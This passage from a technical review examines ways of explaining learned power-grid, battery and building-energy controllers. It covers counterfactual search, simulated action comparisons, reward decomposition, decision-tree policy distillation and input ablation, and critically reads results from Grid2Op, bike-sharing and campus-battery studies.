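where d measures distance. If any other action will do, the condition becomes π(s′) ≠ π(s). Software often solves a softer version, which Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, give for a classifier. For a policy it is

s′ = argmin [ L(π(s′), b) + k·‖s − s′‖² ],

where L is large when the policy is far from choosing b, and k sets the penalty for moving away from the real state. If k is too large, the search can stop at a state where the policy still acts as before, so someone has to run the policy on the result to check it.

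For the toy battery, distance can be the number of inputs that change. Starting from (1,1,0), removing the charge gives (0,1,0) and lowering the current price gives (1,0,0). Either change stops the discharge, so the two answers are equally near. Raising the later price gives (1,1,1), where the battery still discharges, but at 4 kW. That counts as a counterfactual only if the operator asked what would have changed the discharge, rather than what would have stopped it.

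A program that returns a single answer will leave out one of the two, perhaps only because of the order in which it lists the inputs. *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) uses counterfactual search to repair grid problems that have no feasible solution, and its method includes a term that favours a varied set of answers.

Closeness also depends on units. Suppose a more realistic controller discharges when the price is above €80 per MWh and the battery holds more than 5 kWh. The price is now €95 and the battery holds 40 kWh, so to change the decision, the price would have to fall by €15 per MWh or the charge by 35 kWh. The price change is nearer because 15 is less than 35, but if the software records charge in MWh, the charge has to fall by only 0.035 and becomes the nearer change. Analysts can avoid this by dividing each change by how much that input normally varies,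 but then the answer depends on the reference data, as it does for Shapley values.

A useful counterfactual should also change few inputs. Squared distance favours spreading the change over many inputs, because changing one input by 10 gives a distance of 100, while changing two inputs by 5 each gives only 50. The sum of absolute changes is 10 in both cases, so it doesn't have this bias.

The changed state also has to be plausible. A neural network may switch actions after hundreds of tiny changes to its inputs that no engineer would regard as a reason. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, studied this problem in driving and a video game, where earlier methods had produced counterfactuals with cars beside the road or two paddles for one player. They trained a small network to copy the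 controller using a few readable quantities, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. They then found the smallest change that altered the copy's action and tested it on the original controller, since the counterfactual might be true only of the copy.

Finally, the two nearest answers for the toy battery differ greatly in reachability, or how soon the system could get to the state each describes. The price can drop at the start of the next market period. If the battery holds 40 kWh and discharges at 10 kW, it loses about 0.8 kWh in a five-minute step and takes four hours to empty. The answer about charge is also rather trivial, since no policy could discharge an empty battery.

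Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that definitions of counterfactuals written for one-off classifications don't carry over directly to controllers, whose decisions form sequences and depend on goals and plans. Their search method, *RACCER* (2023), counts the actions between the real state and the changed one. It also favors states that those actions would reach reliably despite randomness, along a path the policy would probably take. Counting actions works better for battery charge than for prices or line outages, which can change in the next step whatever the controller does.

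### One change in demand, five changed readings

In a simple example, three identical lines join substations A, B and C in a triangle, with a generator at A. Demand at B rises by 30 MW, so the generator has to produce 30 MW more, ignoring losses. Of the extra power, 20 MW takes the direct line from A to B, and 10 MW goes through C because that route has twice the impedance. The one change in demand has altered five readings: demand at B, generation at A, and the flows on all three lines.

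A search that treats these readings as separate inputs might find that the controller would not have acted if the flow from A to B had been 20 MW lower. That state cannot occur, because with everything else unchanged, B would receive 20 MW less than it consumes.

As with attribution, the remedy is to change the causes and let a power-flow solver calculate the readings. If u lists the quantities that can vary independently, such as demand, generator settings and which lines are in service, the problem becomes

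minimize ‖u − u₀‖ subject to π(h(u)) = b,

where u₀ holds their present values and h runs the solver and returns the full set of readings. The rule about changing few things then applies to u. A 30 MW rise at B counts as one change in demand, even though five readings move.

Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, use this kind of search to explain decisions by conventional optimization software. An outer search varies demand, and for each candidate demand an inner optimization finds the cheapest dispatch that respects the limits on lines and generators. In their five-node example, the cheapest generator could produce 500 MW but runs at 233.8 MW, and a user asks why it isn't producing at least 400 MW. The smallest change in demand that would achieve this is an increase at one node from 140 to 190 MW.

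Total demand rises by 50 MW and the cheapest generator's output by 166.2 MW, so the other four generators together produce 116.2 MW less. The extra demand also relieves the line between nodes 1 and 4. An engineer would probably check the line between nodes 4 and 5 first, because of the four lines at their limits, it was the one where a higher limit would have saved the most money per megawatt.

Fritz and Bukhsh apply the same idea to a daily schedule. A more expensive generator covered the morning peak because demand rose too quickly for a cheaper one. If demand at 7 a.m. had been about 18 MW lower, the cheaper generator could have run, and the schedule between 5 a.m. and 2 p.m. would have changed.

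These answers depend on what the search is allowed to change. Fritz and Bukhsh vary only demand, although they note that generators' bids could vary too. Their grid model is also a linear approximation that leaves out voltage levels, so a voltage controller would need a fuller solver. A learned policy has no optimality conditions to build into the search, so each candidate must be run through both the solver and the policy network.

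### Four search methods on a bike-sharing system

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four ways of generating counterfactuals for a learned controller. A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour as conditions change. They used a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. Its PPO controller receives 38 inputs and decides how many bikes to move and between which stations.

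One of the methods, GANterfactual-RL, trains a generative network on recorded states to turn a state in which the policy takes one action into a realistic-looking state in which it takes another. The other three are versions of RACCER that search through states the simulator can reach. RACCER-HTS searches a tree of possible actions. RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary search over future actions, and RACCER-Rewind does the same for past actions. Advance might find that the toy battery will stop discharging after four more hours, and Rewind might find that it would not be discharging now if it had not charged last night.

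The team tested 100 of the 306 states the controller encountered, choosing those with a large gap between the best and worst action. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the tested states.

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Share of inputs changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 50,000 s | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER-HTS | none | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
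| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

The lowest share of inputs changed was 31%, or about 12 of 38. The generative method changed about 26. An operator could hardly read either set of changes as a reason, though some changes may follow from others, as line flows follow from demand.

Closeness scores ranged only from 0.557 to 0.567, a difference too small to matter. The paper's text describes RACCER as slightly better on this measure, but RACCER-HTS has the lowest score in the table, where higher is better. Each method returned only one counterfactual per state, so none would have shown both answers for the toy battery.

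The 99% success rate looks less impressive because any change of action counted as success. The controller chooses a source station, a destination and a number of bikes up to ten, so moving nine bikes instead of ten would have been enough. Plausibility meant satisfying three rules about station capacity. The RACCER methods passed every time because they take their states from the simulator, which is also a good reason to use a power-flow solver in a grid version. A generative network would have to learn the laws of power flow from examples, and the one tested here broke much simpler rules 18% of the time.

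The 35 seconds RACCER-Advance takes would fit within a five-minute switching cycle if a grid simulator ran as fast as the bike simulator, but would be far too slow for emergency load shedding. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

### Few uses with learned energy controllers

Published counterfactual explanations of learned grid, building or battery controllers are hard to find. According to Gajcin and colleagues, earlier work on counterfactuals in reinforcement learning had covered only simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Butt and Schäfer mention counterfactual explanations for energy controllers as future work.

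The closest energy studies explain systems other than reinforcement learning controllers. Fritz and Bukhsh explain an optimizer, and *From Facts to Foils* (2025) develops counterfactuals for smart homes and offices that run on fixed rules. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) and *Counter-Dyna* (2026) use counterfactual models to help train heating and cooling controllers, not to explain the controllers' decisions to a building manager.

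Two related methods from other fields could be useful in energy. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the smallest change to a series of actions that would have improved the result, with insulin doses as its example. The same search could show a building manager the smallest change to yesterday's charging schedule that would have lowered the bill. Deshmukh and colleagues instead look for the smallest change to the policy itself that reaches a chosen level of performance. That could help an engineer improve a controller, but it doesn't explain a decision the controller has already made.

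### Running both actions forward

A program can compare two actions by simulating each from the present state under the same demand, weather and outages. Any difference in the results is then due to the actions. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) extends this to whole policies, so an operator could compare the learned controller with any other way of running the system.

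Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, made such comparisons on the 14-substation grid in Grid2Op. They took 2,860 states that followed a line outage and simulated each one eight times over five steps, each time with a different first action, such as reconnecting a line or changing generators' output, and no action after it. They used the results to train a neural network to predict each action's consequences, so that a controller could choose between actions without running the simulator.

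The predictions were good enough for control. When two changes in generation had different effects on the highest line loading, the network ranked them correctly 80.6% of the time. The grid failed in 12.2% of test episodes with this controller, compared with 53.3% with no action and 11.1% when the controller used the true simulator to compare the same actions.

But one of their examples shows why good choices don't guarantee good explanations. With a line at 180% of its limit, the controller chose to reconnect line 17. The network predicted that the highest line loading would be 173.1% after this action and 177.4% after doing nothing. The simulator gave 87.0% and 176.2%. The choice was right, but the network had underestimated its benefit by a factor of about 20. An operator who saw the predictions might reasonably have rejected the action, because they showed a line still at 173% of its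 limit.

Even with an accurate simulator, the result depends on what happens after the first action. Liu and Tian assume that the controller then does nothing, while a Q-value is calculated on the assumption that it keeps following its policy. An action that helps only if a second switching action follows ten minutes later will look poor under the first assumption and good under the second. Liu and Tian's simulations also replay the demand that actually followed, whereas a control room has only a forecast.

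The operator should be able to specify the alternative used for comparison, since almost any action looks good next to a sufficiently bad one. Britain's system operator already faces "why not" questions about its conventional software, because generators complain when it passes over their cheaper offers. Fritz and Bukhsh describe a regularly updated dataset in which the system operator lists the actions it took, its reasons and the alternatives it dismissed.

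An operator may also want to compare the controller with an established routine across many situations. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes explanations that list the controller's action only where it differs from a policy the user already knows. If a new switching controller mostly followed the existing operating manual, this list could be short.

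### Splitting the difference into euros

Simulation shows what would happen, but a controller that uses Q-values chooses according to what it expects to happen. Reward decomposition makes those expectations easier to read by splitting the reward into named parts and learning a separate Q-value for each. If C is the set of parts, then

R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a) and Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a),

where both sums run over every c in C. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the comparison of two actions, known as the reward difference explanation, as the difference between their lists of Q-values. For each part it is

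Δ_c = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b).

Suppose the toy battery's controller compares the value of discharging now with the value of waiting. Both values are in euros and include expected later earnings or losses.

| | Discharge | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| Battery wear | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Penalty for nearing a limit | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| **Total** | **3.5** | **2.0** | **+1.5** |

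The controller discharges because €3.00 of extra revenue outweighs €1.50 of extra costs. A manager can dispute each item, for instance by pointing out that the battery is old and wears faster. When the reward has many parts, a minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages combined, which here is revenue alone.

The same method could explain why a grid controller chose an action with a Q-value of 0.84 over one with 0.81. The survival part might be 0.50 for both, the overload part 0.30 and 0.20, and the cost part 0.04 and 0.11. The controller would then have chosen the first action because its advantage in spare line capacity outweighed its higher cost.

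The parts add up to the total value only if they all describe the same future behaviour. During training, each Q_c moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest total value there. If the wear estimate instead used the action that is best for the battery, it would describe a more cautious controller than the real one.

A PPO controller has no Q-values to split into parts. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended value decomposition to a broad class of algorithms that train a policy alongside a value network, and used it to help developers find out why learning fails. For PPO, the parts explain the predicted return rather than the choice of action, as Shapley scores for a critic do.

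Some controllers also lack a reward that can be split into parts. Zetto and colleagues scored 98% using tree search with a reward based only on survival, compared with 56% for a reward that combined several objectives. Designers could still train extra networks to predict overloads or costs for a survival-only controller. Those predictions would be useful to an operator, but they would not be reasons for the controller's choice, because its reward never included overloads or costs.

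Even a reward with several parts can produce an uninformative explanation. In the bike-sharing study, the penalty is 100 points for a missing bike and 0.01 for moving a bike. The penalty for moving ten bikes is therefore a thousandth of the penalty for one shortage, so nearly every comparison will depend mainly on shortages.

Decomposition also does not show when rewards are expected to arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a value combines rewards from many possible futures into one number, and instead explains an action by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it. The €5.00 of revenue might come within the hour or depend on a price peak tomorrow evening, and a manager would have more reason to doubt the second.

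### Wrong values and wrong rewards

Suppose the revenue from discharging will really be €3.20, less than the controller estimated. Discharging is then worth €1.70 and waiting €2.00, so waiting is better. The explanation still shows €3.00 of extra revenue outweighing €1.50 of costs. It correctly describes why the controller chose to discharge, even though that choice was a mistake. Controllers that pick the highest Q-value are prone to this mistake because they are more likely to choose actions whose value they overestimate.

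Now suppose the revenue estimate is right, but the designer set the wear cost too low, and discharging really costs €3.00 in battery life. Waiting is again better by €0.30, and the explanation again looks the same.

An engineer can find the first error by comparing predicted and actual revenue over many discharges. A similar comparison of rewards won't reveal the second, because the reward the controller receives will include the same €1.20 for wear that it predicted. Finding that error requires outside evidence, such as a test of the battery's remaining capacity. An omission from the reward, such as a reserve for the forecast storm, is even harder to notice because the table has no line for it.

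Simulation can reveal poor value estimates if the program also records what the controller predicted. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) trains a controller to predict which states will follow each action, then subtracts the predictions for one action from those for another. The method worked on small problems such as blackjack and balancing a pole, though its explanations were noticeably less clear for a DQN. On a grid, an engineer could compare such predictions with a power-flow simulation. If the controller predicts that a switch will relieve line 12 but the simulation shows no relief, the engineer can investigate that prediction.

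### Checking an action without explaining the network

An operator may not care how the model produced its proposal. They may accept a proposed switch simply because a simulation shows that it relieves an overload without causing another, and that their own alternative doesn't. A simulation can also answer the kind of questions that operators in Westerbeck's study raised about proposed topologies, such as those about new congestion and voltage.

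This is a good argument for showing operators simulated comparisons, which help them judge whether an action is acceptable but don't explain how the controller works. The comparison would be equally convincing if a colleague had suggested the switch or a program had picked it at random. The operator can therefore use the comparison without trusting the network, but learns nothing from it about what the network will propose next time.

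The distinction is less sharp for controllers that use simulation to choose. If a neural network shortlists actions and the final choice is based on simulations of them, the simulated results are the actual reason for that choice, and showing them explains that step faithfully. The operator still won't know why the other actions never reached the shortlist. In the tree-search controller that Zetto and colleagues used as their baseline, a single decision could involve up to 250 simulations, so any explanation short enough to read would have to omit most of them.

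A simulated comparison is also a less independent check if it uses the simulator the controller was trained on. If that simulator sets one line's limit too high, the controller will have learned to use the extra capacity, and the comparison will wrongly show that its action is within limits. A comparison on a separately maintained grid model, using current measurements, is a better check.

The simulation also has to cover what worries the operator. Liu and Tian add no further outages after the one that starts each episode, so an action that leaves the grid unable to survive the next failure can still rank first. To check N-1 security, the program would have to repeat the simulation with each remaining element out of service. The lines alone would require up to 20 more runs per action on their small grid, and many more on a national one.

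## Decision trees that imitate a neural controller

Attribution scores, counterfactuals and simulated comparisons each deal with one decision. An engineer who wants an account of the whole policy can instead train a simpler model to copy it, a technique called policy distillation. The neural policy is the teacher and the simpler model is the student. When the aim is explanation, the student is usually a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests such as "is line 12 above 90% of its limit?" Each path ends in a leaf, which specifies an action.

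### Copying a policy step by step

1. Run the teacher in a simulator and record the states it meets.
2. Label each state with the action the teacher chose.
3. Fit a tree to the labelled states, with a limit on its depth or number of leaves.
4. Compare the tree's choices with the teacher's in states kept out of the training data.
5. Put the tree in control of the simulator, so that its own actions determine which states it meets next. Engineers call this running it in closed loop.

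The fourth step gives the tree's fidelity. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) calculates it as

fidelity = (number of held-out states where T(s) = π(s)) / (number of held-out states),

where T is the tree and π the policy. The closed-loop run measures how well the tree does the teacher's job, which is a separate question.

The usual fitting algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), works from the top down. It tries every test, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats the process on each side until the tree reaches the size limit. For the toy battery, the best single guess for all eight states is 1.75 kW, with a total squared error of 91.5. Testing either charge or the current price first reduces the error to 67, while testing the later price first reduces it only to 87. The order of the columns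 in the data may therefore decide whether charge or the current price comes first, so the top test in a tree doesn't necessarily use the input that matters most to the policy.

Suppose CART tests charge, then the current price, and stops there.

| Leaf | Tree's discharge (kW) | Controller's discharge (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | 0 |
| Charge, low price now | 0 | 0 |
| Charge, high price now | 7 | 10 or 4 |

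The tree correctly predicts whether the battery discharges in all eight states, so its fidelity on that measure is 100%. It predicts the exact power in only six of the eight, or 75%, because its 7 kW output is the average of 10 and 4, and the controller never discharges at 7 kW. A tree with a single leaf that always gives 0 kW would also score 75%. Adding a test on the later price would make the tree match the controller's power in all eight states.

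The same thing happens with larger controllers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that copies a neural controller for balancing a pole. The network varies its force smoothly, while the tree switches rapidly between a few fixed levels. A battery that behaved like this might wear out faster, and its manager would misunderstand how the original controller behaves.

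### Which states the tree learns from

If a grid controller does nothing in 95% of the recorded states, a tree that never acts has a fidelity of 95%. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the states used to measure it. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* for a small problem, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. They trained their trees on equal numbers of each action and measured agreement at every combination of 100 evenly spaced positions and 100 evenly spaced speeds. A transmission grid has hundreds of readings, so a similar set of states would be impossibly large, and most of the states would violate the laws of power flow.

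Recording only the states that the teacher visits causes another problem once the tree is in control. If the teacher always keeps a certain substation split and the tree wrongly merges it, the tree then has to act in a state that its training data doesn't include. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how such errors compound. A student that errs with probability ε in the teacher's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For a day of 288 five-minute steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 83 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.3 if errors didn't lead to further errors. This is a worst case, but high fidelity in the teacher's states can't rule it out.

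Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first round collects states and labels from the teacher as usual. In later rounds, the student controls the simulator, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action it would take there. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new student and repeats. At the end, it keeps the student that does best in validation. A neural policy can label as many states as the engineer wants, whereas labels from human experts are expensive.

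Under certain mathematical conditions, the best student's total reward then falls short of the teacher's by roughly u·T·ε, where ε is the error rate over the collected states and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. When the teacher can quickly repair a mistake, u is small. But if one wrong switch blacks out the grid, every later reward is lost, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε.

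Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore give more weight to the states where mistakes cost most. Their algorithm, VIPER, collects states as DAgger does and then draws the training examples in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a),

where V(s) is the value of following the teacher and the minimum is over all actions a. If the values on a calm afternoon range from 98 to 100, the weight is 2. If they range from 10 to 90 just before a cascade of line failures, the weight is 80, and the tree sees that state 40 times as often.

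Bastani and colleagues also constructed an example in which ranking two students by how often they match the teacher's actions puts the worse one first. That student copies the teacher at almost every step but misses the single turn that leads to the reward, and earns nothing. The other disagrees with the teacher at almost every step but earns nearly the full reward by another route.

On the video game Pong, VIPER's smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes (tests and leaves), compared with 7,967 for ordinary DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. DAgger's mathematical guarantee also doesn't apply to VIPER, because decision trees don't meet its conditions.

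PPO does not learn Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. A state then gets a large weight when the policy assigns some action a very low probability. A PPO policy can put nearly all its probability on one action when the choice is trivial and spread it across several in an emergency, so the weighting may emphasize trivial states over emergencies.

Both algorithms are designed to produce a student that performs well, which is slightly different from describing the teacher. DAgger adds states that only a mistaken student would reach, and the tree must use some of its leaves for them. VIPER concentrates on states where the choice of action matters most. This suits an operator who wants to understand emergency decisions, but its tree may be less accurate about ordinary days.

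### How large a readable tree can be

A tree with enough leaves can copy a very complicated policy, but it no longer gives people the overview they wanted. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies* had about 1,800 leaves at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. Software can always list the tests that led to an action, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided.

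Smaller trees are somewhat less accurate. On most tasks in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as the neural controllers they imitated, but they scored much lower when controlling simulated running and walking robots.

Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) tried to use a small number of decision-tree tests more efficiently in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, a collaboration between Ghent University and the heat pump manufacturer Daikin. The teacher was a DQN that chose among five power levels using the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature.

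The method uses soft trees, in which each node sends a state left with probability σ(α(w·x + b)). Here x is the list of inputs, w and b are learned numbers, α sets how sharp the boundary is, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because these probabilities change smoothly, the tree can be trained the same way as a neural network. After training, each node keeps only the input with the largest weight and becomes an ordinary yes-or-no test. This makes the tree readable, but a node that had combined the hour with the outdoor temperature then ignores one of them.

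Van Puyvelde and colleagues add each new node at the leaf that differs most from the teacher, whereas a standard soft tree has the same depth everywhere. They compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests over 14 days. With enough tests, their uneven trees earned rewards closer to the teacher's than full trees of the same size did. They assume that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to understand. They also compare only rewards, not how often the tree and teacher chose the same power level.

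### A tree that outperformed its teacher

The most detailed test on a power grid is *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026), from the University of Latvia. They trained a PPO controller on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid, with 219 possible switching actions. After 200,000 training steps, the policy was still about as uncertain as an even choice among four actions. They describe the policy as useful but not necessarily fully optimized.

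They then recorded only states in which some line was above 85% of its limit, so that calm periods wouldn't dominate the data. For each state they drew three actions at random from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different labels. They fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest that combined the votes of 100 larger trees. The single tree had 199 nodes and a depth of 18, while the forest had 190,628 nodes in total.

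The test covered 100 new episodes of up to 6,048 steps (three weeks) each. Agreement in the table is the share of test states in which the student picked the teacher's most probable action.

| Controller | Agreement with teacher | Mean steps survived | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | not measured | 1,584 | 3 |
| PPO teacher | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
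| Random forest | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree completed 22 more episodes than the network it was meant to copy. Its agreement with the network rose to 99.9% when a match anywhere in the top three actions counted, but high agreement was easier to reach because two actions dominated the network's choices. In the recorded states, the network selected action 147, which rearranges substation 8, about 2,700 times and action 67, which rearranges substation 3, about 1,540 times.

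The tree's choices are even more concentrated, with one leaf that covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses action 147. The tree disagrees with the teacher in 21.7% of test states. If the leaf covers the same share of the test data, the teacher's top choice is action 147 in at least 67.9% of test states, even if all the disagreements fall in that leaf. A rule that always chose action 147, without checking any conditions, would therefore have at least that fidelity.

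The study doesn't report how such a rule would perform, and its only simple baseline is a controller that does nothing. This omission matters because the tree and the forest survived almost exactly the same number of steps in total, 472,802 and 472,804, despite their different levels of agreement with the teacher. Perhaps both succeeded mainly by putting substation 8 into one good arrangement and leaving it there. Running action 147 alone through the same 100 episodes would test this. If it also completed about 59 of them, the other 99 leaves would contribute very little to the tree's success.

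Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the students improve on the teacher partly because they always choose the same action in a given state, while the teacher's remaining randomness can lead it to pick a poor one. They also suggest that it helped to focus the training data on stressed states, and that trees are well suited to inputs such as which busbar a line connects to. The first explanation implies that the teacher sampled its actions from its output probabilities during the test, though they don't state this. A fairer comparison would also include the teacher always taking its most probable action.

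The tree didn't always operate safely in the episodes it completed. In one, it briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit. Grid2Op allows short overloads, so the episode continued, but Dmitruka and Freivalds treat the spike as a loss of safety margin. In another episode, all four controllers failed at about the same time.

### Why a better controller can be a worse explanation

A perfect copy of the teacher would have made the same mistakes, so the tree's extra completed episodes must come from differences in behaviour, including any caused by removing the teacher's randomness. The tree survived at least 22 episodes in which the teacher failed. An engineer might not find the cause of those failures by studying the tree.

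The two controllers also use different information. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each input across states and measured how much this affected each model. The most important input was the loading of line 11 for the teacher and the busbar connection of grid element 8 for the tree. Most of the tree's other important inputs also described connections. They point out that the tree may be easier to audit because operators think about switching in terms of connections. They also note that its rules may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

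Those are reasonable points about the tree as a controller, but the tree would be misleading as an explanation of the network. If the sensor on line 11 failed, the network's decisions might change while the tree's stayed the same. The selection of training states may have contributed to this difference. Every recorded state already had a heavily loaded line, so the training data contained no examples of low loading leading the network to take no action.

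Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a student with perfect fidelity can rely on different inputs from its teacher when those inputs are correlated. Suppose the toy battery again has two matching charge sensors. The controller may read only sensor A while the tree tests only sensor B, and their outputs will agree until sensor A fails. Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether misleading explanations affect people's trust, using a bail model that relied on race and gender. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when shown a misleading explanation that omitted both as when shown the model itself.

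A student also departs from the controller it imitates when the controller uses information the student never receives. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) trained a neural network to copy two rule-based controllers on a 14-substation grid. The network chose the same action in only 76% of test cases, yet on the intact grid it completed 96% of days, compared with nearly 100% for the controllers it copied. They suspect that much of the disagreement arose because the rule-based controllers simulated each action with a forecast, while the network saw only current measurements, so two nearly identical states could have different labels. A decision tree given only current measurements would have to attribute the choice to some measurement, because it could not test the forecast.

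When lines failed at random, de Jong and colleagues' best combination of network and simulation completed 95.2% of days, compared with 92.4% for the better rule-based controller. They suggest that the network neglected rare actions and so favoured common ones that work in many situations. Favouring common actions may be good for the grid, but an explanation needs to include the rare ones, because they are often the ones an operator will question.

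The way engineers label the states has a similar effect. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) trains a student on scores for all the workable actions instead of the expert's single choice, and the student outperforms the expert. According to the paper, single labels pass on the expert's biases, such as a preference for actions that relieve one overload but leave the grid unstable later. Losing those biases improves the controller, but an engineer who wants to understand the expert needs a copy that keeps them.

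Neither better performance nor simplicity alone is therefore evidence of a good explanation. In *Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning in Hardware-Constrained Energy Management Systems* (2026), small home-battery controllers outperformed the larger ones they were trained to imitate in up to 60% of 20 buildings. The small controllers are also neural networks, so they don't explain the decisions they imitate.

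### A building battery reduced to three actions

In a study at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), by contrast, the tree was readable but lost most of the performance of the neural controller it imitated. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, used measurements taken between June and September 2024 from a campus office building with solar panels and a battery. Their controllers received the battery's charge, demand, solar output, weather, prices and one-hour forecasts of price and demand. Of the six algorithms they compared, A2C earned the most.

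The A2C policy could set any battery current between −60 and +60 amperes. To fit the tree, the team reduced this range to three classes (charge, idle and discharge) and limited the tree's depth to 5. The tree first tests whether the battery is more than 90% full. If so, it chooses discharge. Otherwise it tests inputs such as the battery's power, the current price, the price forecast for half an hour ahead and the humidity.

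| Controller | Profit relative to existing operation |
|---|---|
| A2C policy | 568.49 |
| Tree copying A2C | 29.34 |
| Existing operation | 0 |
| Tree copying existing operation | −1,420.42 |

The paper reports these figures in euros, but its reward formula multiplies power by price and omits the length of the time step, so the figures are safer to read as relative scores. By that measure, the tree kept about 5% of the A2C policy's gain.

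Some of the loss may come from using only three classes, since "charge" covers both a trickle and full power. The shallow tree could also be choosing the wrong class, or small errors could be leading it into unfamiliar states. The team could separate these causes by running the original policy with its currents rounded to three values. If the profit stayed high, the loss would come from the tree's tests.

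Butt and colleagues say that the trees approximate the learned policies and can't replace them. They do suggest the A2C tree as a transparent replacement for the building's existing control, because its result of 29.34 is above zero. The margin is thin for a test on the last fifth of three months of data.

The tree that copies the existing operation is a useful check on the method. The real system scores 0 by definition, while its copy scores −1,420.42, so the copy clearly misses something important. It has leaves for charging and discharging but none for idling, and the paper concludes that the existing system never idled in this period. But the same paper describes that system as idle at night, when demand is low, so the tree probably failed to capture idling that did occur.

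The team also ran the trained policies on a simulated building and fitted new trees to their decisions there. The new A2C tree relied mainly on battery charge and solar output, while price and humidity had largely dropped out, even though the policy was the same and only the states had changed. A building manager reading either tree would need to know which conditions it describes.

Butt and colleagues assessed the decision trees by their structure and by whether the rules made sense to experts. Tests with people were outside the study's scope, and no building manager read the trees. Their conclusion that the approach increases trust is therefore not based on any measurement.

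### Removing an input and training again

Butt and colleagues rejected SHAP, arguing that a learned policy depends on sequences of states and actions, so scores that add up over separate inputs would be unstable. They did not test this. A policy still maps one state to one action, so Shapley scores for that action are well defined. Linked inputs are a stronger objection, but they also cause problems for trees.

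As an alternative, the team removed one input at a time, trained a new controller without it and compared the profits.

| Input removed | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568.49 | 222.94 |
| Battery charge | −294.26 | −368 |
| Solar output | 356.62 | 62.38 |
| Demand | 591 | 436 |
| Price | 31.03 | 310 |
| Demand forecast | 429.92 | −9,237.12 |
| Price forecast | 332 | 212.28 |
| Humidity | 32.5 | 342.13 |

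Both algorithms do badly without the battery's charge, as an engineer would expect. Other rows are harder to believe. Removing humidity hurts A2C nearly as much as removing the price, while PPO earns more without either. Humidity might roughly indicate the time of day, since it tends to fall during the day and the controllers receive the date but not the hour. But the table has only one figure for each combination, and training results can vary a lot between runs, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to humidity and how much to luck.

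Even with many runs, this test would measure how well a new controller performs when trained without an input, whereas an operator wants to know how much the existing controller relies on that input. A2C earned slightly more without current demand, so Butt and colleagues conclude that current demand is unimportant and the forecast matters more. But the original A2C policy may still depend heavily on its demand reading and could act badly if that sensor failed.

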